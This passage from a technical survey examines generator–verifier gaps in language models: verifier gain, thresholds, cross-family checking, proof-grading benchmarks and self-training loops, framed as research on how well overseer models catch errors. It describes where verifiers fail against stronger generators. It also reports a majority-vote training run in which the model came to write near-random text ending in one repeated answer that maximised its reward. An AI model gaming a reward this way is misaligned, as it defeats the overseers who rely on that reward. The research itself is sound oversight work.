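### Verifier gain

That second reason matters for the measure that Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced. Verifier gain is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy:

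$$\text{Gain} = \text{Precision} - \text{Accuracy}$$

For one problem, verifier gain equals the GV-gap, so it is also 24 points in the example. It estimates how much a system would improve by resampling until the verifier accepted an answer, but calculating it takes only one round of verdicts. Lu and colleagues checked the estimate on 144 generator–verifier pairs and found that it tracked the actual gains from resampling, more closely with a limit of ten attempts than three.

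Over many problems the two measures can differ, because precision pools the accepted answers from the whole dataset, while the GV-gap rescales within each problem. Suppose the generator solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The verifier accepts three-quarters of the answers to the easy problem and a quarter of the answers to the hard one, whether or not they are right. Its pooled precision is 70% and the generator's accuracy is 50%, so the verifier gain is 20 points. The GV-gap is zero, because filtering doesn't raise accuracy on either problem.

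Real verifiers' scores partly track how easy a task is. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.59 between a verifier's average score on a task and how often the task was solved. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one was 0.79 when the answers could come from any task, and 0.75 when both came from the same task.

### Agreement between the two roles

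Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use "gap" for inconsistency rather than for a difference in accuracy. For example, the small model Gemma-2-2B confirms that a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". With olives it is the other way round: "fruit" is the likeliest continuation, but the model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The paper measures the gap by the correlation, over many candidate answers, between the model's log-odds of writing an answer and its log-odds of accepting it. (Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).)

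Closing this gap means making the two scores agree, which doesn't require either to become more accurate. On a category task like the poodle example, training raised the correlation between the scores from 0.76 to 0.94, but the model became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a synonym task, the correlation also rose, while a measure of the generator's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 51.1%.

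### What narrowing means for each measure

The table shows which way each accuracy-based measure moves after three kinds of change. It leaves out the correlation in *RankAlign*, which can rise or fall after any of these changes.

| Measure | Better verifier | Better generator | Less varied answers (in the extreme, identical for each problem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-gap | Widens | Widens, then narrows | Falls to zero |
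| Relative gap | Widens | Widens | Falls to zero, or is undefined on solved problems |
| Selection shortfall | Narrows | Widens, then narrows | Falls to about zero |
| Verification minus generation accuracy | Widens | Narrows | Can stay the same |
| Verifier gain | Widens | Widens, then narrows | Can stay the same |

The figures in the "better generator" column hold only if the verifier keeps accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers. With the first example verifier, the GV-gap is 13 points for a generator that is right 10% of the time, 24 points at 40% and 16 points at 70%. The gap is smaller when right answers are rare, and also when they are so common that little room for improvement remains. In practice, a stronger generator makes errors that are harder to detect, and Song and colleagues found that a fixed verifier's gap shrank as the generator became more capable.

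The example for the last column has 100 problems. The generator gives the same answer to each problem every time, and it gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Its average accuracy is still 40%, but neither filtering nor a perfect verifier can improve on it, because no problem has both right and wrong answers to choose between. Verifier gain can still be 24 points, since the verifier may accept 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones as before. Lu and colleagues interpret verifier gain as the benefit of resampling, which assumes that the generator has some chance of solving the problem. A majority vote fails even more plainly when answers stop varying. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement with a model's most common answer in place of a verifier, and this test accepts every answer once they all agree.

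So whether narrowing the gap must improve generation depends first on the measure. The selection shortfall can narrow without any change to the generator, as Weaver and the example both show. A narrower GV-gap may mean that the generator improved, the verifier got worse, or the answers became more uniform. The difference between verification and generation accuracy narrows if generation improves or verification gets worse.

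Training that improves the overseer without improving the generator should therefore widen the GV-gap and narrow the selection shortfall, while the generator's own accuracy stays the same. That pattern would be consistent with training that is neutral in the weights, but it rules out neutrality in use for that generator, because the better verifier raises the accuracy of the filtered answers, from 64% to 86% in the example.

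### Getting a score from the verifier

Song and colleagues compare three ways of getting a judgement from a model. The cheapest is to ask whether an answer is correct and read off the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$\hat u(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{"Correct"})}{P(\text{"Correct"}) + P(\text{"Incorrect"})}$$

This gives a continuous score without any written reasoning. The second way is to have the model write a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. This was more stable in the paper's results, but the most common score was 10 for every model whose scores were plotted, so many answers tie. The third is a knockout tournament, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance, so five rounds reduce 32 answers to one. Later rounds tend to help less, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the verifier tends to favor. The order of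 presentation can also affect the result, so it helps to measure how often the model prefers the answer shown first.

These methods often disagree about individual answers, so keeping only the answers that pass several of them can work better than using one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports further improvements from finer scoring scales, repeated evaluation and splitting a judgement into separate criteria. But written verification takes more computation, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that verifiers that output only a number were more practical under realistic computing budgets.

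Calling the same verifier repeatedly doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose each right answer to the example problem has an 80% chance of acceptance on each call, while 40% of the wrong answers have a 75% chance and the rest have none. A single call still accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all the right answers but also 40% of the wrong ones, so filtered accuracy falls from 64% to 62.5%. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the accuracy attainable with unlimited samples whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Majority votes among real model judges met this condition on one mathematics benchmark but not on a science benchmark.

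### Setting the threshold

A threshold can accept answers above a fixed score on every problem, or it can keep a fixed share of the answers to each problem. This choice can determine whether a gap appears. When Song and colleagues tested a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, accepting answers with a "Correct" probability of at least 0.7 gave a gap of +3.8 points, but raising the cutoff to 0.8 gave −6.6. Keeping a fixed share gave positive gaps at both settings they report. A fixed cutoff may also reject every answer to a hard problem, so filtered accuracy can't be calculated for that problem.

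A strict threshold can increase the GV-gap while making the system less likely to submit a right answer. Suppose a verifier accepts only 20% of right answers to the example problem and 1% of wrong ones. Filtered accuracy is 93%, so the GV-gap is 53 points, more than double the original verifier's. With ten samples, though, the strict verifier often accepts nothing, and the system submits a right answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the original.

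A developer should set the threshold on separate labelled data so that it isn't fitted to the test questions. Song and colleagues found that most models had similar best thresholds on the same task, so a threshold found with a small model may also work for a larger one. They warn against assuming that a threshold will carry over to a different task.

### Balancing the labels

The share of right answers in the test set affects some measures of a verifier more than others. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of violations and cleared 85% of acceptable responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a judge that cleared everything would score 91.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy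 on violations and its accuracy on acceptable responses, so it doesn't depend on how common violations are. On this measure the first judge scores higher, 81% to 75%. Youden's *J*, the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate, ranks judges in the same order.

Comparing a right answer with a wrong one balances the labels automatically. If the verifier gives numerical scores, a developer can calculate the AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUROC requires no threshold, but if the verifier will be used to select answers, the developer should compare only answers to the same problem, for the same reason that verifier gain can mislead.

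However, verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ in how useful they are for choosing answers. The original example verifier has a balanced accuracy of 75% and a filtered accuracy of 64%. A verifier that accepts half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones also has a balanced accuracy of 75%, but its filtered accuracy is 100%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for a different purpose, comparing how often models show some behaviour. A developer who plans to filter answers also needs the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

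### Choosing how many samples to draw

The measured gap depends on the number of answers per problem and the number of verdicts per answer. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each problem and one verdict on each answer, and they note that several verdicts would be better. Drawing many answers matters most on hard problems, where a small sample may contain no right answer for the verifier to find. The sampling temperature should stay the same across comparisons, because a lower temperature makes answers less varied and can shrink the gap without any change in the model's weights.

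Averaging across problems too early also distorts the results. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in a mathematics test 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 96% of the time. The actual figure, calculated problem by problem, was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Early averaging also distorts the selection shortfall, since *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss from imperfect selection depends on the generator's coverage as well as the verifier's error rates. A developer who records the generator's accuracy and the verifier's two acceptance rates for each problem can calculate every accuracy-based measure in the table from that data.

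## What measurements show across tasks and models

In most published measurements, a model gains only a few percentage points by filtering its own answers, and on some tasks it gains nothing. Gains tend to be larger when a model checks answers from a weaker or less similar model. Studies that seem to conflict mostly differ in the task, the scoring method or the source of the answers.

### Arithmetic, trivia and Sudoku

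Song and colleagues had each model generate answers and then filter them using its own judgments. They tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, because assistant training can already include rounds of self-improvement. The table gives their results for four sizes of Qwen-2 on GSM8K, Natural Questions (short factual questions) and 4 × 4 Sudokus. Accuracies are percentages and gaps are percentage points.

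| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | GSM8K relative gap | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 0.14 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

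The GSM8K figures come from written scores, and the filter kept answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. The relative gap grows steadily with model size, though the gap itself does not. Song and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable scoring method, the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of computation used to train the base model.

That trend has exceptions. In the older Qwen-1.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model had a lower relative gap than the 4-billion one under the same scoring method. The trend also did not appear in two of the three families of assistant models tested. Scoring answers by the probability of the word "Correct" gave more erratic results. With that method, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model lowered its own GSM8K accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas written verdicts raised it by 1.8 points.

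Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, because the models' gaps were zero or negative under nearly every scoring method. Their figures support this for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. But two other models they name gained when the filter kept the answers with the highest "Correct" probabilities, the smallest Qwen-2 model by 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B by 2.3. Both gained less than a point when the filter used written verdicts. It seems safer to conclude that very small models can't write useful verdicts, even if their probabilities carry some information.

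On Natural Questions, no model gained a full point, and several lost one or two. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check an answer against. The test used only "Correct" probabilities, so it doesn't rule out a small gain from written verdicts.

Complexity theory gives more reason to expect a gap on Sudoku than on the other tasks. The largest Qwen-2 model almost tripled its accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%, and Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%. Most of the other models gained nothing, and Llama-3 70B got worse, even though the prompt listed the rules to check. Song and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining data contains plenty of checked arithmetic but few checked Sudokus, though they proposed this after seeing the results.

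Lu and colleagues covered more tasks, using nine benchmarks and 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Verification helped most on GSM8K, Sudoku, 3-SAT and AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It helped less on questions about science, social science and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one, and on matrix multiplication, where the obvious check is to repeat the calculation. Sudoku looked much easier to verify than it had in Song and colleagues' study, possibly because Lu and colleagues used 9 × 9 grids with only 12 empty cells and mostly newer models.

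### Recognising a fact before producing it

Natural Questions can't show how a factual gap develops, because nobody knows how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences stating each fact and fine-tuned eight models on them, two sizes from each of four families. Then they asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right, once with the correct cure and once with a wrong one. The training data contained none of these questions.

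All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For part of training, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. The gap then closed as generation caught up, except in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini, where it persisted throughout. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell smoothly during this period and did not reflect the gap opening or closing.

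Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. Larger models kept more of their ability to verify, as did models that had trained for longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, the answer to each fact was changed and the models were trained on the new version. They soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify, they accepted both. None of the training sentences marked the old answer as now wrong. A verifier trained this way could approve outdated claims that it would almost never generate.

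Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They couldn't control what these models had trained on, so they compared facts that get different amounts of coverage. They used closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made wrong candidates by changing the prices by up to 2% and the scores by up to ten points. With the oldest and least-covered facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With better coverage they could verify it, and with the best coverage they could do both. They didn't reach this last stage for lottery numbers in any year.

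Averaged over the three datasets, GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time and gave the right verdict 73% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. The smallest version, GPT 5.4 nano, produced no right answers and gave the right verdict 39% of the time, so its gap was 39 points even though guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models, but in both families the smallest version was worse at both tasks, and its accuracy fell more on generation than on verification.

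More reasoning barely changed how many facts the models could produce. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept claims, whether correct or wrong. The model accepted 90% of correct claims instead of 82%, and rejected 61% of wrong ones instead of 64%. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a set of lottery numbers by arguing that the question was probably a made-up test of hallucination, which can lead to the right verdict even if the model has no memory of the fact.

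The models also confused old facts with current ones, as in the updating experiment. When asked whether a song held a certain position in the US singles chart in a given week, they were more likely to reject a random top-ten song than the song that held that position a week earlier or later.

### Why the two studies of facts disagree

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on facts, while Davidson and colleagues found large ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions covers well-known facts, which models can already generate as well as they can verify. But the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly, so this can't be the whole explanation unless models know nearly every fact in the set either fully or not at all.

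The source of the candidate answers probably matters more. In Song and colleagues' test, the model judges its own samples. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, the researchers supply both the right and the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, accepts its right answers with probability *t* and accepts its wrong ones with probability *f*. The definition of the GV-gap then gives

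$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The gap is zero if the model never produces the right answer (*p* = 0), even if it would recognise that answer. It is also zero if the model accepts its own mistakes as readily as its correct answers (*t* = *f*).

GPT 5.4's results on NBA games from around 2013 show how much the benefit of filtering could depend on which wrong answers the model has to reject. It produced the right score half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected altered scores 88% of the time. If these rates applied equally to every game and its own mistakes were as easy to reject as the altered scores, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy by 37 percentage points. But its own mistakes are scores it finds plausible, so they may be harder to reject. If it accepted 75% of them, the gain would be less than 2 points.

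This explanation is an inference, because neither study tested one model on both kinds of candidate for the same facts, and the two studies used different models. But it fits both results and suggests which one applies to an overseer. An overseer usually judges another model's claims, so it can benefit from recognising facts it couldn't have produced. However, a capable model's false claims are likely to be harder to reject than a randomly altered basketball score.

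### Whose answers the verifier checks

Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families and measured the gap for each pair, to separate the effects of the generator and the verifier. When only one model's size changed, the gap grew with a larger verifier and shrank with a larger generator. When a small model checked a larger one, as an overseer may have to, the gap was not always positive.

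*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder errors are to detect when a stronger model makes them. Fourteen open-weight models and GPT-4o each served as both generator and verifier on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. To compare errors fairly, the researchers kept only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Most verifiers accepted correct answers at a high rate, whichever model wrote them.

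The examples in the paper suggest why verifiers catch fewer errors from stronger generators. Weak generators' answers often contained contradictions that the verifier could notice. Strong generators' answers tended to contain one early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by reasoning consistent with it. The researchers repeated the test with two verifiers that write long chains of reasoning before giving a verdict, and these also caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

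A fixed verifier usually helps weak and middling generators most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. A test of whether a verifier is neutral in use should therefore include generators weaker than the one it was built to oversee, since they may gain the most.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether using a verifier from a different model family helps. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and usually largest when they checked answers from other families. Better problem-solvers were no better at improving their own answers, and were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

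The researchers offer two explanations. One is that models favour solutions that resemble their own. The researchers measured how similar different models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models that wrote more like them. The other is that some models check their work before giving an answer, which would leave fewer easy mistakes for another round of checking to find. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

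Some of the advantage of checking other families may come from differences in generator strength. When a strong model checks itself, it has to catch a strong generator's errors. The average for other families includes much weaker generators, whose errors are easier to catch and whose accuracy has more room to rise. Models of similar strength may also write similar solutions, which would affect the similarity result. Choosing a verifier from another family is still a sensible precaution, but estimating its value fairly would require comparing equally accurate generators.

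### Hard problems and strong verifiers

Problem difficulty mainly affects whether a verifier recognises a right answer. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by how often their 15 models solved the problem. Verifiers accepted more right answers as problems got easier. How often ordinary assistant models rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, but the two long-reasoning verifiers rejected more of them on easier problems.

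One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. The answer is 1/3, because Bob has six balls after Alice's move, two of them the same colour, and he has to return one of those two for the contents to match. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct solution.

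This strategy can make a verifier worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, because none matches its own. If the wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of those, so its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for chance. On the hardest ordinary-language reasoning problems, several verifiers scored below 50%.

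Across all problems, models that solved more were better verifiers on average, which Lu and colleagues also found. But the relationship varied with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's solving ability (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% as solving ability increased. On easy problems, models that could solve almost everything still differed widely in how well they verified.

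Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a filter. GPT-4o was clearly better when weak or middling generators attempted problems of medium difficulty. The two helped about equally on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong generators, mostly because neither helped much. Replacing the small verifier with a frontier model therefore made little difference for very hard problems and strong generators, where people most want an overseer to work. These are older models, so the exact limits have probably moved.

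### Grading proofs in 2026

A model can't grade a proof just by comparing final answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models at writing and grading proofs. The writing test has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The grading test has 888 proofs written by models and marked by experts with PhD-level training. The table shows some of the results in percent.

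| Model | Undergraduate proofs written correctly | Doctoral-level proofs written correctly | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
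| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote far better proofs than gpt-oss-120b, but the two were almost equally accurate at judging proofs, because both accepted most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was much stricter. It rejected 95 valid proofs, all but one because it treated a minor issue, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. A model may also overlook a kind of mistake in others' proofs that it rarely makes in its own. Only 2 of the 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs were structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, but it missed such an error in 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted.

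The last column matters most for oversight. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs but adequately explained the flaw for only 55%. When it rejected an invalid proof without adequately explaining the flaw, a person relying on its critique would have looked for the problem in the wrong place or missed part of it.

These figures don't give a GV-gap, because the researchers had left out proofs that were easy to judge, which made grading harder, and because an automatic verifier scored the proofs in the writing test, while experts had marked those in the grading test. The results are better suited to comparing models. On 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both tests, Kong and colleagues found a weak rank correlation of 0.21 between writing proofs and a combined grading score. Writing proofs had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs but −0.49 with accepting valid ones, which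 suggests that better proof-writers were partly just stricter graders. GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of valid proofs on these problems. The comparison has just 11 entries, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different levels of effort.

Olympiad proofs seem easier to grade. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models on proofs that people had already graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest difference given how much better frontier models are at solving such problems. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models, but were on average 13 percentage points more likely to accept flawed ones. They were also less consistent when asked to judge the same proof three times.

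Part of the difference came from the prompts. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because it led the model to reject so many correct proofs. The researchers read through gpt-oss-120b's mistakes and found that it sometimes repeated a flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing step itself without noticing that the proof lacked it. One of their new prompts made use of this tendency to fill in steps by asking the model to repair the proof and mark it wrong if the repair was more than trivial.

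Naik and colleagues then combined 12 judgements from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight judgements were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, matching or beating the frontier models, which judged each proof with a single prompt. Measurements of how well models verify therefore depend partly on the prompts used, and a weak result may mean that nobody has found the right ones.

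By mid-2026, leading models were useful but unreliable graders of proofs written in ordinary language. The scores in these two studies are probably out of date, because the research-level results described earlier came mostly from newer or unreleased models. But nobody relied solely on another model's verdict to establish those research-level results.

### Why a correlation between models doesn't settle the training question

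It is tempting to conclude from the correlation between solving and verifying that an overseer can't improve without becoming a better problem-solver. But models differ in size, data and training, and all of these can affect both skills. Suppose a model's generation score *G* and verification score *V* are

$$G = C + g \qquad \text{and} \qquad V = C + v$$

where *C* is general ability, *g* and *v* are skills specific to each task, and all three vary independently from model to model. The correlation between the scores is

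$$\text{corr}(G,V) = \frac{\text{Var}(C)}{\sqrt{(\text{Var}(C)+\text{Var}(g))(\text{Var}(C)+\text{Var}(v))}}$$

If general ability *C* has a variance of 9 and each specific skill a variance of 1, the correlation between generation and verification is 0.9. Even then, training that raises only the verification skill *v* would leave generation unchanged, whereas raising *C* would improve both. The correlation among existing models is the same in either case, so it can't show which kind of training a developer has. For the same reason, the weak correlation in *AdvancedMathBench* doesn't show that a model could learn to grade proofs without learning to write them.

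To find out, researchers have to change one model and test both skills before and after, as some of these studies do. The clearest case is Davidson and colleagues' work with invented facts, where early training raised verification while generation stayed near zero, and later training on other facts damaged generation far more than verification. The two skills can therefore change separately within a single model, at least for simple facts. But continuing the same training usually closed the gap, so a developer who wanted to keep it would have to know when to stop.

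Naik and colleagues' prompts improved verification without any training, so the model's ability to write proofs could not have changed. Prompting is the simplest way to get a better verifier without changing the weights, although it only draws out ability the model already has.

Lu and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a base model into a reasoning assistant. This training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% in Qwen3. Afterwards, the models were better at improving other families' answers but gained less from checking their own, because they accepted more of their own mistakes. Training aimed largely at solving problems can therefore make verification look better or worse, depending on whose answers the model checks.

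A developer of overseers needs evidence in the other direction. Kong and colleagues came close to providing it when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model to grade proofs. Before training, the model wrote only 27% of the undergraduate proofs correctly. After training, it graded held-out proofs better than GPT-5.5 did, though it combined eight verdicts per proof and GPT-5.5 used one. Kong and colleagues did not report whether the trained model also got better at writing proofs.

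## Why the gap closes when a model trains on its own checked answers

A model that can tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones can use that ability to improve. Self-improvement methods have the model check its own answers, then retrain it on the ones it accepts. This usually makes the model better at generation, but each round also narrows the gap that made the improvement possible.

### One round of the loop

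The version that Song and colleagues study has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes many answers to each problem in a training set.
2. **Verify.** The same model scores each answer.
3. **Filter.** A program discards the answers that score below a threshold.
4. **Retrain.** The developer fine-tunes the model on the answers that remain, and the new model starts the next round.

After the third step, the surviving answers are more accurate than the model's ordinary output, and the difference is the GV-gap. The fourth step tries to make the model write such answers without a filter. If the retrained model's accuracy comes within ε of the filtered accuracy, then

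$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t) - \varepsilon$$

where *f*<sub>t</sub> is the model after *t* rounds and *J* is its accuracy. In the earlier example, filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 64%. If retraining falls short of that by at most 3 points, the new model is at least 61% accurate.

### Why a second round adds nothing in the ideal case

Suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and retraining is perfect. Write *w*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the verifier accepts answer *y* to problem *x*, and 0 if it rejects it. After one round the model's distribution is

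$$f_1(y \mid x) = \frac{f_0(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the share of the original answers to *x* that the verifier accepts. Filtering again multiplies by *w* a second time. Since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, this changes nothing, and the gap is zero.

In the example, the verifier accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones out of 100. The retrained model writes only answers like these 50, in the same proportions, so 64% of its answers are right. The verifier accepts all of them, including the wrong ones, so filtering with it again leaves accuracy at 64%.

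The same algebra shows how a model can lose right answers. Suppose it solves a hard problem 5% of the time, and the verifier rejects that unfamiliar solution while accepting a common wrong one. If the retrained model perfectly fits the accepted answers, the chance that 100 samples include a right answer (pass@100) falls from 99% to zero, while pass@1 falls by only 5 points.

Graded scores close the gap more gradually. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(*s*/β), where *s* is its score and β limits how much the model changes. If the scores stay fixed, *t* rounds multiply it by exp(*ts*/β), and probability shifts to the highest-scoring answers until only those are left. If the highest-scoring answer to a problem is wrong, accuracy on that problem eventually falls to zero.

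If a verifier's verdicts vary from one call to the next, a second round can remove wrong answers that the first accepted. Suppose the verifier accepts each wrong answer with an independent 30% chance each time, and each right one with an 80% chance. A second round would then raise accuracy from 64% to 83%. But verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. If 40% of the wrong answers each pass three-quarters of the time and the rest never do, the average acceptance rate for wrong answers is still 30%, but the second round raises accuracy to only 65.5%.

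### What happens over several rounds

In practice, retraining moves a model only part of the way towards the filtered answers, so errors remain for later rounds to remove. Researchers also test on new problems, where the model may behave differently than on its training problems. Because the generator and verifier share weights, retraining the generator also changes the verifier.

These differences delay saturation only briefly. Song and colleagues ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, this took four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored answers by the probability of "Correct" instead of writing out a verdict, its gap nearly vanished after one round. That scoring method had larger effects on individual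 problems, so one round brought the model closer to always getting many of them right or always getting them wrong.

For the same model, pass@k rose when *k* was small and fell when *k* was large. Replacing the model's verdicts with ground-truth labels prevented the fall, but replacing them with verdicts from a fixed 72-billion-parameter model, which was stronger but still imperfect, did not. This fits the algebra, in which the loss comes from accepting wrong answers and retraining on filtered answers need not cause it.

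*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-checking with checking against an answer key. The task was to work out which people in a logic puzzle are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B was trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. Each training example paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected, and training made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

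Average accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The last gain is doubtful because 44.1% is the best result from four acceptance thresholds, and the other three left the model below 43.3%. When the researchers used the answer key instead of the model's own verdicts for the third round, the same two-round model reached 52.6%. The model could therefore still learn a lot from these puzzles, even though training on its own verdicts had almost stopped helping.

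Qi and colleagues also found that self-training raised pass@1 but left pass@32 largely unchanged. The model got more reliable at puzzles it could already solve occasionally, but gained little ability to solve others.

### When agreement replaces correctness

A majority vote can replace the verifier in the training loop. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. With two of their three training sets, accuracy on separate mathematics contests rose about as much as with ground-truth rewards, peaking at roughly double the original model's accuracy.

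The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. All 32 answers then agreed, so the reward was close to its maximum.

The gap therefore closed in two ways during one run. Early on, the most common answer was right often enough that training on it improved generation. Later, the model's answers stopped varying, so voting could no longer improve on a single answer. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen it jump just as the model stopped solving problems.

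Stopping early prevented the collapse, and a small labelled test set was enough to choose when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Using fixed votes, collected once from the original model, also kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, so letting the verifier change along with the generator seems to have brought little benefit in this case.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

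*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared five rules for choosing which solutions to train on. In every round, the model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem. The table shows the model's accuracy on the test problems, in percent.

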